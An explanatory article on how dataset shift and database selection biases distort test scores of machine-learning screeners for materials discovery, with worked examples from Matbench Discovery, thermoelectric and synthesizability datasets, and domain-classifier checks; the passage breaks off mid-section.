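# Evaluating learned screeners and AI systems when deployment differs from the training and test data

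## A model tested on one population and used on another

A learned screener is a model trained on labelled examples and used to pick a few cases out of a large pool for further work. Some of the largest pools are in materials science. *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023) estimates that experimenters have tested around a hundred thousand element combinations, that simulations have covered around ten million, and that ten billion or more four-element materials are plausible. The standard test of whether a candidate is stable is density-functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation of its energy that is too slow to run ten billion times. Researchers therefore run a fast model on the pool first and use DFT only on the candidates that the model ranks highly.

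A screener learns from a database. For crystal stability this is often the Materials Project, a public collection of computed compounds that held about 154,000 crystals when Riebesell and colleagues wrote. The screener's developers then measure its performance on a test sample, a set of labelled cases kept out of training. The deployment population is all the cases on which the model will actually be used. These three groups seldom come from the same distribution, although textbook machine learning assumes they do. In Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark for stability screeners, models learn from the Materials Project and are tested on the WBM dataset, whose makers took known crystals and swapped in chemically similar elements. The benchmark's designers wanted that difference because a real search also includes materials unlike those in the training data. But the benchmark score measures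 performance on WBM, and a laboratory that generates its candidates another way has a different population.

### Two gaps

The gap between the training data and the deployment population affects how often the model errs. A screener trained on few intermetallics (compounds of metals with one another) will probably misjudge many of them. The gap between the test sample and the deployment population affects only the accuracy of the measured error rate. Either gap can exist without the other. A screener trained on a poor database but tested on a random sample of the deployment candidates will do badly, and its score will be accurate. A well-trained screener tested only on easy oxides will do well in deployment, but its users have no good reason to trust the score.

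How much the training gap hurts depends on the learning method. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, showed that logistic regression, which models the probability of an outcome directly from the inputs, settles on the same answer with a biased training sample as with a random one, provided that the bias depends only on the inputs, that no kind of input is missing altogether and that there is enough data. In one experiment, on a standard dataset of personal records, she made people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set. For logistic regression the penalty for the bias shrank as the training set grew. For naive Bayes, a method that treats the features as independent of one another once the outcome is known, the error rate rose. (The good news for logistic regression also assumes that the model has the right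 mathematical form, which real models usually lack.)

A change in population can affect evaluation even when it doesn't affect training, because a classifier's average performance depends on who is in the population. Zadrozny concluded that accounting for selection matters more when evaluating a classifier than when training it.

Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, make the same distinction for clinical risk models between tailoring a model to a population and assessing how it performs there. If someone else has already built the model on outside data, an evaluator can assess it without tailoring it, and can use every available labelled case for testing. This holds even if the model predicts poorly or has the wrong form. A finished screener is a fixed rule that turns inputs into predictions, so to estimate how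 often it fails in deployment, an evaluator has to compare the test sample with the deployment population, but does not need to know the distribution of the training data.

It still matters whether the training data included the test cases. Riebesell and colleagues removed 11,175 materials from WBM because their final structures matched ones in the Materials Project, with the same elements on the same kinds of site. A model could have scored well on those materials by memorizing its training data.

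### Expected loss under a population

Write x for the input (for a crystal, its elements and their arrangement), y for the outcome (stable or not) and h for the screener. A loss function ℓ(h(x), y) puts a price on each prediction, the simplest being 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A population is a joint distribution p(x, y), and the expected loss of h under p is

R(h; p) = E[ ℓ(h(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from p.

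With the 0-or-1 loss, this is the error rate. The formula includes p because a screener's error rate is defined only for a given population.

An evaluator with n labelled test cases averages the model's losses on them. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, set out the standard result that this average is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss under the distribution that produced the cases. Test cases from p_test therefore estimate R(h; p_test), but the user wants R(h; p_dep). Collecting more cases from p_test makes the estimate of R(h; p_test) more precise but doesn't reduce the difference between the two.

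Here is an invented example, with made-up figures throughout. A stability screener is right on 95% of oxides and 70% of intermetallics. Its test sample holds 900 oxides and 100 intermetallics, so it gets 855 + 70 = 925 of 1,000 right and scores 92.5%. The laboratory that adopts it has a pool that is 40% oxides and 60% intermetallics. If the accuracy within each group carries over, the screener will be right on

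0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 70% = 80%

of that pool. Its error rate goes from 7.5% to 20% with no change in the model and no mistake in the testing. Nothing about the training data appears in the sum.

Steingrimsson and colleagues call a variable like material class, with which the model's expected error varies, a "prediction error modifier". When a modifier's distribution differs between the two populations, the test score is likely to be too high or too low. If the pool were 99% oxides, the same screener would be right on 94.75% of cases, and the test score would slightly understate its accuracy. Even a large shift in a variable unrelated to the errors does not bias the test score.

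The estimate depends heavily on that condition. Suppose the laboratory's intermetallics contain combinations of elements that the test sample barely covered, and the screener is right on only 55% of them. Then the overall figure is 71%, and nobody could tell this from the test data. Any estimate of deployment performance from old labels must assume that something stays the same between the two populations, and the usual classification of shifts lists what that might be.

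### What changes and what stays the same

Any joint distribution splits into two factors, in either of two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y).

In the first version, p(x) is the mix of inputs and p(y | x) is the chance of each outcome for a given input. In the second, p(y) is the frequency of each outcome and p(x | y) is the mix of inputs among cases with that outcome.

**Covariate shift** means that p(x) differs between the populations while p(y | x) is the same. The move from the Materials Project to WBM is a fair example from materials science, and Riebesell and colleagues describe it this way. They label crystals using the convex hull of the Materials Project, which is the lowest energy that its known compounds, alone or in combination, can reach at each composition. A compound on or below the hull counts as stable because it has no known mixture to break down into. The hull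 is fixed, so a given crystal gets the same label in either dataset, and only the mix of crystals changes. Measuring performance requires the whole conditional distribution to match, and Steingrimsson and colleagues point out that equal averages are not enough. If energies for some kind of compound had the same mean in both populations but varied more in deployment, the mean squared error there would be larger.

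**Label shift** means that p(y) differs while p(x | y) is the same. Suppose a group builds a test sample by drawing equal numbers of stable and unstable compounds at random from WBM. The compounds in each class are typical of that class in WBM, but the prevalence (the share of stable compounds) is 50%, compared with about 15% (32,942 of 215,488) in the cleaned WBM set. This difference has a large effect on a screener's precision, the share of selected compounds that are stable. The leading model in the December 2024 version of Matbench Discovery found 86.4% of the stable compounds and correctly rejected 95.3% of the unstable ones, which gave it a precision of 77% on WBM. With the same two rates, its precision would be about 95% on the balanced sample and about 16% in a pool where one compound in a hundred is stable.

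**Conditional shift** means that p(y | x) differs, so the same input leads to different outcomes, or to different frequencies of outcomes. This can happen with crystals because stability is judged against competing compounds, and the list of known competitors grows. *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026) reports a recalculated version of the WBM test set, assessed against two hulls. Against a hull equivalent to that of the Materials Project, 21.5% of the compounds are stable. Against the hull of Alexandria, another database of computed compounds, 12.5% of the same compounds are stable, so roughly four in ten of the apparent discoveries are lost. Riebesell and colleagues met the same problem in their own test set, where only about 20,000 of some 33,000 stable compounds stay on the hull once the WBM compounds also compete with one another. They kept the old hull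 because, with a changing one, each new compound could retroactively turn an earlier success into a failure. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a laboratory that checks its candidates against today's databases is using a different y.

These categories can overlap. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, explain that a change in the frequency of outcomes normally changes p(y | x) too, even when the meaning of the outcome stays the same. Take an input that is equally common among stable and unstable compounds. A compound with that input has a 50% chance of being stable in the balanced sample and about a 15% chance in WBM. So label shift usually brings conditional shift with it, but one can calculate this conditional shift from the two prevalences. If stable and unstable compounds never share an input, p(y | x) stays at 0 or 1, and the same change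 counts as both label shift and covariate shift. González and colleagues use or list eight names for label shift, including "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "global drift".

The type of shift determines which error rates from the test an evaluator can assume will hold in deployment. Under covariate shift, these are the error rates for each kind of input, so the evaluator can give each test case an importance weight based on how much more common its kind is in deployment than in the test data. Under label shift, they are the error rates within each outcome. If there is conditional shift with no known form, the test labels alone do not justify either assumption.

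### How a case came to be recorded

It is hard to say which shift one is facing by staring at two datasets. It's often easier to ask how the test cases got into the file. Zadrozny's device for this is a selection indicator s, attached to every case in the population of interest, with s = 1 if the case entered the data and s = 0 if it did not. The test sample then follows the distribution

p(x, y | s = 1) = p(x, y) × P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1),

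and everything turns on what P(s = 1 | x, y) depends on. If it is constant, the sample is a random one and the ordinary average is fine.

Selection may depend on **recorded inputs**. In the invented example, suppose that the 1,000 test cases, 90% of them oxides, were drawn from the laboratory's own pool, which is 40% oxides. Each oxide must then have been 13.5 times as likely to be selected as each intermetallic. If the choice within each class was random, p(y | x, s = 1) equals p(y | x) and the result is covariate shift. The score can still change a lot. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates two forms of this selection, one favouring cases close to the model's decision boundary, where prediction is hard, and the other favouring cases far from it. For a stability screener the boundary is the hull, and Riebesell and colleagues found that even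 accurate energy models produce many false positives close to it. A test sample with too few near-hull compounds will therefore overstate the performance of almost any model. This bias can be corrected as long as every kind of compound in deployment had some chance of entering the sample, a condition known as overlap.

Selection may depend on **the outcome**, as when chemists write up only the syntheses that worked. If it depends only on the outcome, p(x | y) stays the same while p(y) changes, which is called label shift.

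Selection is hardest to handle when it depends on unrecorded factors related to the outcome. Suppose a file lists each compound's elements and proportions but not its crystal structure, and 30% of all compounds with a certain composition are stable. Experts who could see the structures sent mostly the promising ones for calculation, so 60% of the recorded compounds with that composition are stable. The same input then has a different chance of being stable among the recorded compounds than among all compounds. This is conditional shift, even though nobody looked at the outcome when choosing.

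Zadrozny advises recording every variable that influenced selection, including those with no direct effect on the outcome. For evaluation, the screener need not use these variables as inputs, as long as the evaluator has them for both test and deployment cases. Adding structure to the file would turn the experts' choice back into selection on recorded inputs, but often the factor is a hunch that nobody wrote down. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows formally that when past decisions about which cases to label depended on unobserved factors correlated with the outcome, the average loss on the labelled cases can differ from the true loss even with unlimited data. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) covers the case where the evaluator observes some of the variables behind selection and has only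 summary statistics for the others. As its title indicates, it aims to bound the bias rather than fully correct it.

Authors disagree about which of these should be called "sample selection bias". Zadrozny mostly uses the term for selection on the inputs. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues), uses it only for selection that depends on the outcome, and calls the rest covariate shift. In its broad sense, the term covers any error that arises because the process that selected the data favoured some cases over others.

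The usual data cannot confirm the assumption that p(y | x) is the same in both populations. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, call it untestable when the target population supplies inputs but no outcomes, and propose varying the assumption by degrees and measuring how much the performance estimate changes. The laboratory in the invented example could list the composition of every intermetallic in its pool and still not know whether the screener is right on 70% of them or 55%.

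## How materials databases were assembled and what they leave out

A compound enters a database only after several people have dealt with it. Someone has to think of trying it, someone has to make it or calculate it, and someone has to publish the result. In terms of the selection indicator s, these steps multiply:

P(s = 1 | x, y) = P(tried | x, y) × P(completed | tried, x, y) × P(published | completed, x, y).

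Somebody then turns the result into a label. This step determines what y means in the file, but not whether the case is included.

It helps to consider separately which experiments chemists run and which results they publish, because the two can depend on different things. Suppose, with invented figures, that reagents A and B each give a good crystal in 40% of attempts. Chemists try A 900 times and B 100 times, and publish only their successes. The database then holds 360 crystals made with A and 40 made with B. The choice of experiment depended on the reagent (x), and the decision to publish depended on the outcome (y), but nobody could infer this or the 40% success rate from the 400 records alone. An evaluator has to find out how the chemists chose reagents and decided what to publish.

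### Choosing what to try

Chemists' choice of reagents is a well-documented example. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) studied metal oxides that crystallise in hot, pressurised water around an organic molecule called an amine. The Cambridge Structural Database, where chemists deposit such structures, held 5,010 of them, made with 415 amines. Seventy of those amines accounted for 79% of the structures. The group's own notebooks were similarly narrow in pH. Over three years, three students ran 557 reactions to make vanadium borates, almost all of them at pH 8, the value in the published recipe.

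Popular amines showed no sign of working better than unpopular ones when the group tested 55 amines that anyone can buy at similar prices. Of these, 27 were popular and 28 were rare in the database or absent from it. The group ran about ten reactions with each amine (548 in all), drawing the pH and the amount of amine at random from a range centred on the published recipe. At least one reaction gave a crystal good enough for X-ray structure determination with 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and 21 of the 28 others (75%). With so few amines, a modest advantage for the popular ones is still possible. Going by the published standard errors, the true difference could range from about 36 points in favour of the unpopular amines to 12 points in favour of the popular ones. Chemists seem to have chosen reactions mainly by the amine, which the database records, and for reasons that had little to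 do with the outcome.

The habit also affected the models. Jia and colleagues trained some classifiers on 467 reactions that people had chosen and others on 370 random reactions. Both training sets used the same 37 amines. They then tested the classifiers on 110 new reactions with 11 other amines. The best model trained on human-chosen reactions was right on 69% of the test reactions and found 46% of the successful ones. The best model trained on random reactions was right on 79% and found 85% of the successful ones. The two models disagreed about 23 reactions. The model trained on human choices predicted that all 23 would fail, and it was wrong about 16 of them.

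This comparison somewhat favours the random data, because the test conditions were random too. A laboratory that planned to keep working near pH 8 would use the model on a different population of reactions. For two amines in a follow-up, each model recommended reactions that the other rejected. On those reactions, the model trained on human choices did slightly better, with 16 successes in 20 attempts against 12. For six other amines, only the model trained on random data recommended reactions that the other rejected, and at least one of these succeeded for each amine. So the human-chosen data seem to have been adequate for reactions close to the usual recipes and poor for those further away.

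### Making, calculating and publishing

People can make or calculate only some of the compounds they think of. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, describe their constraints in unusual detail. They tried to make 34 three-element compounds that databases list as stable or nearly so. Every target had to be made from elements they had on hand and be suitable for arc melting, a quick and cheap method that fuses the elements with an electric arc. They also removed radioactive and toxic elements and the rare earths from cerium to ytterbium from one of their three candidate lists. These choices are sensible for a laboratory, but because of them the group's success rate may not carry over to compounds that need another method.

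Calculated databases often limit the size of the unit cell, the repeating block of a crystal, because DFT slows down steeply as the number of atoms grows. Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and Jablonka (2025), in *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine learning systems in materials science*, give the example of MP-20, a dataset often used to develop crystal generators, which includes only unit cells with at most 20 atoms. Horton, Dwaraknath and Persson (2021), who work on the Materials Project, warn in *Promises and perils of computational materials databases* of a bias towards small cells and few elements, and of another towards materials that are abundant or useful in technology. A crystal with 60 atoms in its cell could not enter MP-20, so the overlap condition fails for it, and no weighting of the MP-20 cases can show how a screener performs on crystals of that size.

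Failed experiments rarely reach the literature. Joshua Schrier and Alex Norquist, two of Jia's co-authors, remark in their retrospective *After the Paper* that a model trained on reactions that nearly all succeed won't be able to predict failure. *Guiding materials discovery using reaction informatics*, a conference abstract about vanadium selenite crystals, reports a direct test with archived failed and successful reactions, in which leaving out the failures produced overconfident models. If Di Gianluca's group had published only the previously unreported ordered structures, readers would have seen four entries from 34 attempts. Publishing only successes is selection on the outcome, and correcting for it takes outside information about how often experiments fail.

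### Turning results into labels

The band gap of a material is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. Large databases have to use fast DFT methods, which systematically give gaps that are too small. Experimenters have measured only a few thousand gaps, and a database can hold ten times as many calculated ones, which makes calculated gaps attractive as training labels. Horton and colleagues point out that a model trained on them models the simulation technique rather than physical reality.

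An ordinary test will not expose the problem, because the test labels come from the same calculation. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that calculated gaps run 40% low and that a laboratory wants materials with a real gap of at least 3 electronvolts. A screener that imitates the calculation perfectly will predict 2.4 electronvolts for a material whose real gap is 4 and reject it, while scoring perfectly against the calculated gaps. If every gap were low by the same factor, the laboratory could lower its cut-off to compensate, but it has to compare some calculated gaps with measured ones to know whether the factor is the same.

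Labels for whether anyone has made a compound can also be wrong. The usual evidence is an entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a collection of published structures, and the Materials Project marks compounds without such evidence as "theoretical". Di Gianluca and colleagues relied mainly on database flags to avoid known compounds, but a more thorough literature search later found earlier reports of three compounds they had made. One of these, YSnCu, is in the ICSD, yet the Materials Project marks it as theoretical. Training data built from these flags would therefore label YSnCu as a compound nobody has made.

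### Crystals that the format cannot express

When a screener misses a good material, the fix depends on what was wrong with its data. If the input format cannot represent the material, more data in the same format won't help. If the database had too few similar examples, adding more of them will fix the problem. If the labels measured a property other than the one of interest, more labels from the same source will only improve the model's predictions of that other property.

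Disordered crystals are the clearest example of materials that the format cannot express. In an ordered crystal, each position in the unit cell belongs to one element. In a disordered crystal, two or more elements share a position more or less at random, and a crystallographer records the shares, such as 60% iron and 40% cobalt. A DFT calculation needs a definite atom in every position, so the big databases build their hulls from ordered cells. The hulls are also calculated at absolute zero, whereas in a hot furnace the many ways to arrange the atoms favour disorder, and rapid cooling can freeze it in. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, about half of the entries in the ICSD have some disorder. *Quantitative trends in 8 physical properties of 115000 inorganic compounds* (2018) puts the share at about 55% in the PAULING FILE, another collection of crystal structures. That study replaced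 each disordered structure with a few ordered versions and found that averaging over six gave fairly stable predictions of physical properties. Averaging may be good enough for predicting properties, but it can't show whether an ordered compound recommended by a screener will come out of the furnace disordered.

A public dispute about this arose over the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory whose developers reported in November 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the claims and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They found that two thirds were likely to be known, disordered versions of the ordered compounds that the laboratory had set out to make, and that most of the rest were also already known. The developers replied in a correction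 to the original paper (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Author Correction*) that they had meant "new to the prediction platform", not necessarily new to science. They dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. After rechecking the diffraction patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the other 40 reported successes and called four inconclusive.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a hit. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, the correction counts partially disordered versions of a target as successes, which gives 36 successes from 57 targets. Leeman's group would put the number at zero if a hit must be a previously unreported ordered compound. Anyone who uses the A-Lab results as labels has to choose between these definitions, and the choice can determine whether a screener looks excellent or useless.

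Di Gianluca's experiment used the stricter definition. Eight of the 34 targets formed an ordered compound, in either the predicted structure or another ordered structure of the same composition, and three of the eight were the known compounds already mentioned. Ten gave disordered relatives of the predicted structure. Most of the others separated into several substances. Some of these labels are uncertain. In two of the ten disordered samples, the elements sharing a position were iron and cobalt, which scatter X-rays almost identically. The diffraction lines that would reveal ordering would be at most 0.04% as intense as the strongest line, so the data fit an ordered and a disordered crystal equally well.

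Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, trained a neural network to estimate, from a compound's chemical formula alone, the chance that it would be disordered if someone made it. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) compares estimates from this approach across databases. The estimated share of compounds that would be disordered is 80–84% for GNoME, Google DeepMind's collection of predicted crystals. Most GNoME compounds have four or five elements, which makes disorder more likely, so it is fairer to compare only three-element compounds. For those, the estimates are 59–65% for GNoME and 35–39% for Alexandria.

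*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports a figure that looks very different. The researchers searched existing records for a disordered "parent", a crystal that would become the predicted one if its shared positions were filled in an ordered way. They found parents for only 0.73% of a sample of 50,000 GNoME structures. But the search can only find recorded parents, and when the researchers inspected GNoME structures by hand, they linked many to plausible parents in the ICSD. The 0.73% is therefore a poor guide to how many of the compounds would be disordered.

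A small laboratory experiment has tested the higher estimates. The network gave 14 of Di Gianluca's 34 targets a better than even chance of disorder, and none of the 14 formed as an ordered compound. Eleven targets had a predicted chance of disorder below 20%, lay below the hull of the Open Quantum Materials Database and passed a calculated check on their vibrations. Eight of those formed, and none of the other 23 did. The group drew these criteria from the same 34 compounds, so they need to be tested on new ones. The network was also trained on compounds that people have already made, and may be less reliable for unfamiliar chemistry.

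Even a screener built to predict whether chemists can make a compound may be unable to represent disorder. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) describes a model that picked out 45,195 GNoME structures as synthesizable. Of these, 39,067 contain at least one pair of metals whose atomic radii differ by less than 15%. Such metals could swap places, and the model cannot handle crystals in which they do. This limit comes from the format, since *Dis-GEN* (2025) presents a learned crystal generator, trained on the ICSD, whose format allows shared positions. A format that allows only ordered crystals also makes it hard to check for duplicates. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) argues that a predicted ordered crystal should not automatically count as new if it is related to a reported disordered one, and calls for tools to compare the two kinds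 of record.

### Too few similar examples

A database may also have a format that can represent a material but contain few similar materials. Kumagai, Ando and colleagues measured the effect of this on thermoelectrics, materials that turn a temperature difference into electricity, in *Effects of data bias on machine-learning–based material discovery using experimental property data* (2022). They used Starrydata2, a database of values that they and others extract from figures in published papers. They discarded incomplete records and those whose published figure of merit differed by more than 5% from the value they calculated from the other properties. The training and test sets contained 22,338 of the 294,616 thermoelectric records.

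The group trained a random forest (an average over many decision trees) on 21,775 records from papers published before 2020 and tested it on 563 records from 2021 onwards. The inputs were 26 features of the chemical formula plus the temperature. The test records covered 176 formulas, none of which appeared in the training data. The group also defined an applicability domain, the region in which they expected the model to be reliable. Each training material has its own radius, which depends on the distances to its nine nearest neighbours. A new material is inside the domain if it falls within the radius of at least one training material, and the number of such training materials measures how well the data cover it.

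Errors were no larger inside the domain than outside it, and inside it they fell as the number of neighbours rose. The best-covered test materials were mostly tellurium compounds and skutterudites, families that thermoelectrics researchers have studied heavily. Newer families, such as alloys of Mg₃Sb₂ and Mg₃Bi₂, had few neighbours. The model's predictions of thermal conductivity were badly wrong for some half-Heusler alloys, even though these had neighbours. Kumagai and colleagues attributed those errors to scarce training data and to other alloys in the same family that conduct heat well.

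The results don't prove that scarcity alone caused the errors, because a new family may also be harder to predict for other reasons. Removing most of the skutterudites from the training data and testing on skutterudites would separate the two explanations. Either way, when developers split a database at random, the same crowded families fill both the training set and the test sample, so the score is weak evidence of how well a model would do in a search for unusual materials.

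Starrydata2 has few records below 300 K or above 900 K, partly because common instruments don't cover those temperatures. When the group used the model to rank Materials Project compounds, the top candidates at 300 K and 900 K had fewer neighbours than those at temperatures in between. This is a reason to trust the ranking less at 900 K, even for a compound from a familiar family.

### A classifier that learned the source

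Labels can also be wrong because of how a developer combines databases. In *Impact of data bias on machine learning for crystal compound synthesizability predictions* (2024), Davariashtiyani, Wang and colleagues trained the same neural network on two datasets to distinguish crystals that chemists can make from crystals they probably can't.

For the mixed-source dataset, the group took 2,960 crystals from the Crystallography Open Database, a collection of experimental structures, as examples of synthesizable compounds. No database of unsynthesizable crystals exists, so the group generated the negative examples. They picked the 108 formulas that occur most often in the materials literature, reasoning that chemists have probably already found every structure these can form, and used a program to generate 597 other structures for the same formulas. For the single-source dataset, every crystal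 came from the Materials Project, where DFT had adjusted all the volumes in the same way. The 1,068 entries with an ICSD tag served as positives and the 930 without one as negatives.

The mixed-source model was 96.7% accurate on test cases from its own dataset, and the single-source model was 77.8% accurate on test cases from its own. When the group swapped the test sets, the mixed-source model's accuracy fell to 51%. It accepted 94% of the synthesizable crystals in the Materials Project sample, but also 96% of the others.

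The difference was mostly in density. The program that generated the negative examples packed their atoms too tightly, so their densities ranged from 2 to 15 grams per cubic centimetre, while the real crystals clustered around 2. The model could get nearly everything right by rejecting dense crystals, and a crystal's source could be identified from its density. To test this explanation, the group shrank the volumes of the Materials Project test crystals by 55%. The mixed-source model then rejected 70% of the negatives, up from 4%, and also rejected 57% of the crystals that chemists have made.

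Davariashtiyani and colleagues conclude that the single-source model is more reliable despite its lower measured accuracy. They make a strong case against the mixed-source model but a weaker one for the single-source model. On the mixed-source test set, the single-source model accepted a larger share of the negatives (85%) than of the synthesizable crystals (73%). Its accuracy there was 63%, whereas accepting every crystal would have scored about 83%, because most crystals in that set are positives. The researchers regard the model's 94% recall on compressed crystals as evidence that it had learned real features of synthesizability, but the model also accepted 77% of the compressed negatives.

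Drawing all the data from one source removed the density shortcut but did not make the labels reliable. A missing ICSD tag can mean that a compound is impossible, that nobody has tried to make it, or that someone has made it but the database does not flag it. As an easy precaution before training, the group recommends comparing the two classes on properties that should have no bearing on the label, such as density and average atomic mass. Repairing a mixed dataset afterwards is harder. When the group tried to correct the volumes with a fast machine-learned model of atomic forces, the calculation failed for about half of the crystals.

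### A record for any database

Alampara and colleagues propose "evaluation cards" that document the choices behind a test. An evaluator can write a similar one-page record for a database, listing the steps by which cases got in, giving counts where the makers published them, and writing "unknown" where nobody knows. The entry about outcomes and unrecorded judgement needs the most care, because it determines whether the evaluator can reasonably assume covariate shift. The example below is for the single-source synthesizability data, assuming that a laboratory wants to use the model to choose new crystals to make.

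| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the deployment population? | New crystal structures that the laboratory could try to make |
| Who chose the candidates, and how? | Davariashtiyani and colleagues; all negatives come from 108 much-studied formulas |
| What could the makers calculate or synthesise? | Crystals within reach of large-scale DFT, with a bias towards small unit cells and few elements |
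| Which results are missing? | Failed syntheses; number of attempts unknown |
| How did the makers produce the labels? | ICSD tag present: synthesizable (1,068). Tag absent: not synthesizable (930). Flags can be wrong, as for YSnCu |
| What can the format not express? | Disordered crystals, in which elements share a position |
| Which kinds of case are scarce? | Negatives with any formula outside the 108 |
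| Did selection or labelling depend on the outcome, or on judgement that nobody recorded? | Yes: a tag requires that someone tried the compound, succeeded and published. Reasons for trying it unknown |

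## Comparing the database with unlabelled deployment cases

The history of a database suggests how it may differ from the deployment population, but not by how much. A laboratory usually has a list of the candidates it intends to screen, whose outcomes are still unknown. An evaluator can calculate the same inputs for these candidates as for the compounds in the database, which gives labelled cases from p_test(x, y) and unlabelled ones from p_dep(x). The evaluator can compare the two sets of inputs with few assumptions, but needs strong ones to estimate the screener's accuracy from that comparison.

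### Training a classifier to tell the two sources apart

Datasets can differ greatly even when their averages match. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one dataset in which half the values are −1 and half are +1, and another in which half are −2 and half are +2. Both have a mean of 0, but they share no values. A domain classifier, which is a model trained to tell which of two datasets a case came from, can detect such differences and can use many features at once. Using a domain classifier takes four steps.

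1. Label every database case 0 and every deployment case 1, ignoring outcomes.
2. Split the combined cases at random into a training part and a held-out part, keeping repeated entries for one compound together.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label from the inputs.
4. Score the held-out cases and calculate the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve).

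The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen deployment case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen database case, with ties counted as half. At 0.5, this classifier cannot tell the sources apart, and at 1 it separates them completely. In the invented laboratory, oxides make up 90% of the test sample and 40% of the deployment pool, and the rest of each is intermetallics. A classifier that uses only the material class ranks a pair correctly when the deployment case is an intermetallic and the test case is an oxide, which happens in 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of pairs. Another 42% are ties, so the AUC is 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75.

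With few cases, an AUC somewhat above 0.5 may be luck. Shuffling the source labels and repeating the procedure shows how high the AUC gets by chance. *Failing Loudly* (2018) instead applies a binomial test to the classifier's held-out accuracy. If the accuracy differs significantly from chance, the method shows the user the cases that the classifier most confidently assigned to the deployment side. Looking through these is often more useful than the AUC itself, because a chemist may recognise a neglected family of compounds, or a mistake in how somebody prepared the file. (The classifier's scores can also be turned into importance weights, which a later section covers.)

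### Reading the AUC

A high AUC does not imply that the screener will make more errors. A classifier could separate the two files perfectly if one gives cell volumes to two decimal places and the other to three, but this difference would hardly affect a stability prediction. In the oxide example, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 80% even though the AUC was only 0.75.

The cause of a difference matters as well as its size. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* with a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. Recorded activity may fall because customers are listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or because a faulty database join has replaced real activity with zeros, which has no bearing on whether they will cancel. The researchers estimated the model's F1 score, a combination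 of precision and recall, by reweighting old labelled cases to match the new inputs. The estimate was off by 0.01 on average when behaviour had really changed and by 0.16 when the join had failed. In the second case, assuming no change would have been off by only 0.09. Similarly, if a laboratory's candidates have unusually large cell volumes, the crystals may really be different or somebody may have calculated their volumes by another method.

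A low AUC does not rule out conditional shift, because the classifier never uses the outcomes. Labelling the WBM compounds against a different hull changes many of their outcomes but none of their inputs, so a domain classifier comparing the two versions would have an AUC of 0.5. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) constructs similar cases, including one where the inputs stay the same and the deployment labels are randomly corrupted. A low AUC can also mean that the classifier is weak or that its inputs omit the features that differ. For example, a classifier that uses only formulas cannot distinguish two sets of compounds with the same formulas and different crystal structures.

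*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and Lacerda, 2022) presents separate tests for changes in the inputs, in the outcomes, and in the relation between them. Only the input test can be run without labelled deployment cases.

### Superconductors, thermoelectrics and the Materials Project

*Classification-based detection and quantification of cross-domain data bias in materials discovery* (Trezza and Chiavazzo, 2023) used domain classifiers to decide where a materials model can be trusted. Its first case was SuperCon, a database of measured critical temperatures, below which a superconductor loses all electrical resistance. Researchers mostly test materials they expect to do well, so even the poor superconductors in SuperCon are a selected group.

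The pair kept 12,804 compounds from about 33,000 inorganic entries, after dropping entries with no critical temperature or an unusable formula, and compounds whose reported temperatures disagreed too much. SuperCon does not give enough information to determine crystal structures, so the inputs were 145 numbers calculated from each chemical formula. They then drew 12,804 random formulas from the Materials Project, leaving out any in SuperCon, and trained an extra-trees classifier (a vote among many partly randomised decision trees) on 80% of the combined set. The AUC was about 0.99 on the other 20%. With randomly assigned labels it was about 0.5, as expected.

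Kumagai and colleagues had argued that bias between materials databases appears as different distributions of average atomic mass and average electronegativity (how strongly atoms attract electrons). To test whether these two features explained the result, Trezza and Chiavazzo redrew the Materials Project sample to match SuperCon's distribution of first atomic mass, then electronegativity. The AUC was still about 0.99 each time. They did not match both features at once, but it took 36 features to account for 75% of the total importance in the original classifier, so the difference is probably not confined to one or two.

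The second case was ESTM, a database of 872 thermoelectric materials that chemists have made and measured. All four AUCs were the same as for SuperCon, but the ESTM comparison had temperature as a 146th input. Temperature varied among the ESTM materials, while the pair set it to 329 K, the ESTM average, for every Materials Project compound. Unless their feature selection discarded temperature, the classifier could have identified many of the Materials Project compounds by that number alone, a problem the SuperCon result does not have.

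Ordinary testing would have given no warning in either case. A model that predicted critical temperature from the formula had an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.930 on a random fifth of SuperCon, and the corresponding thermoelectric model had 0.792 on ESTM.

Trezza and Chiavazzo propose using the classifier as a filter, so that a laboratory relies on the property model only for compounds that resemble those in its training database. They ran two checks on this idea.

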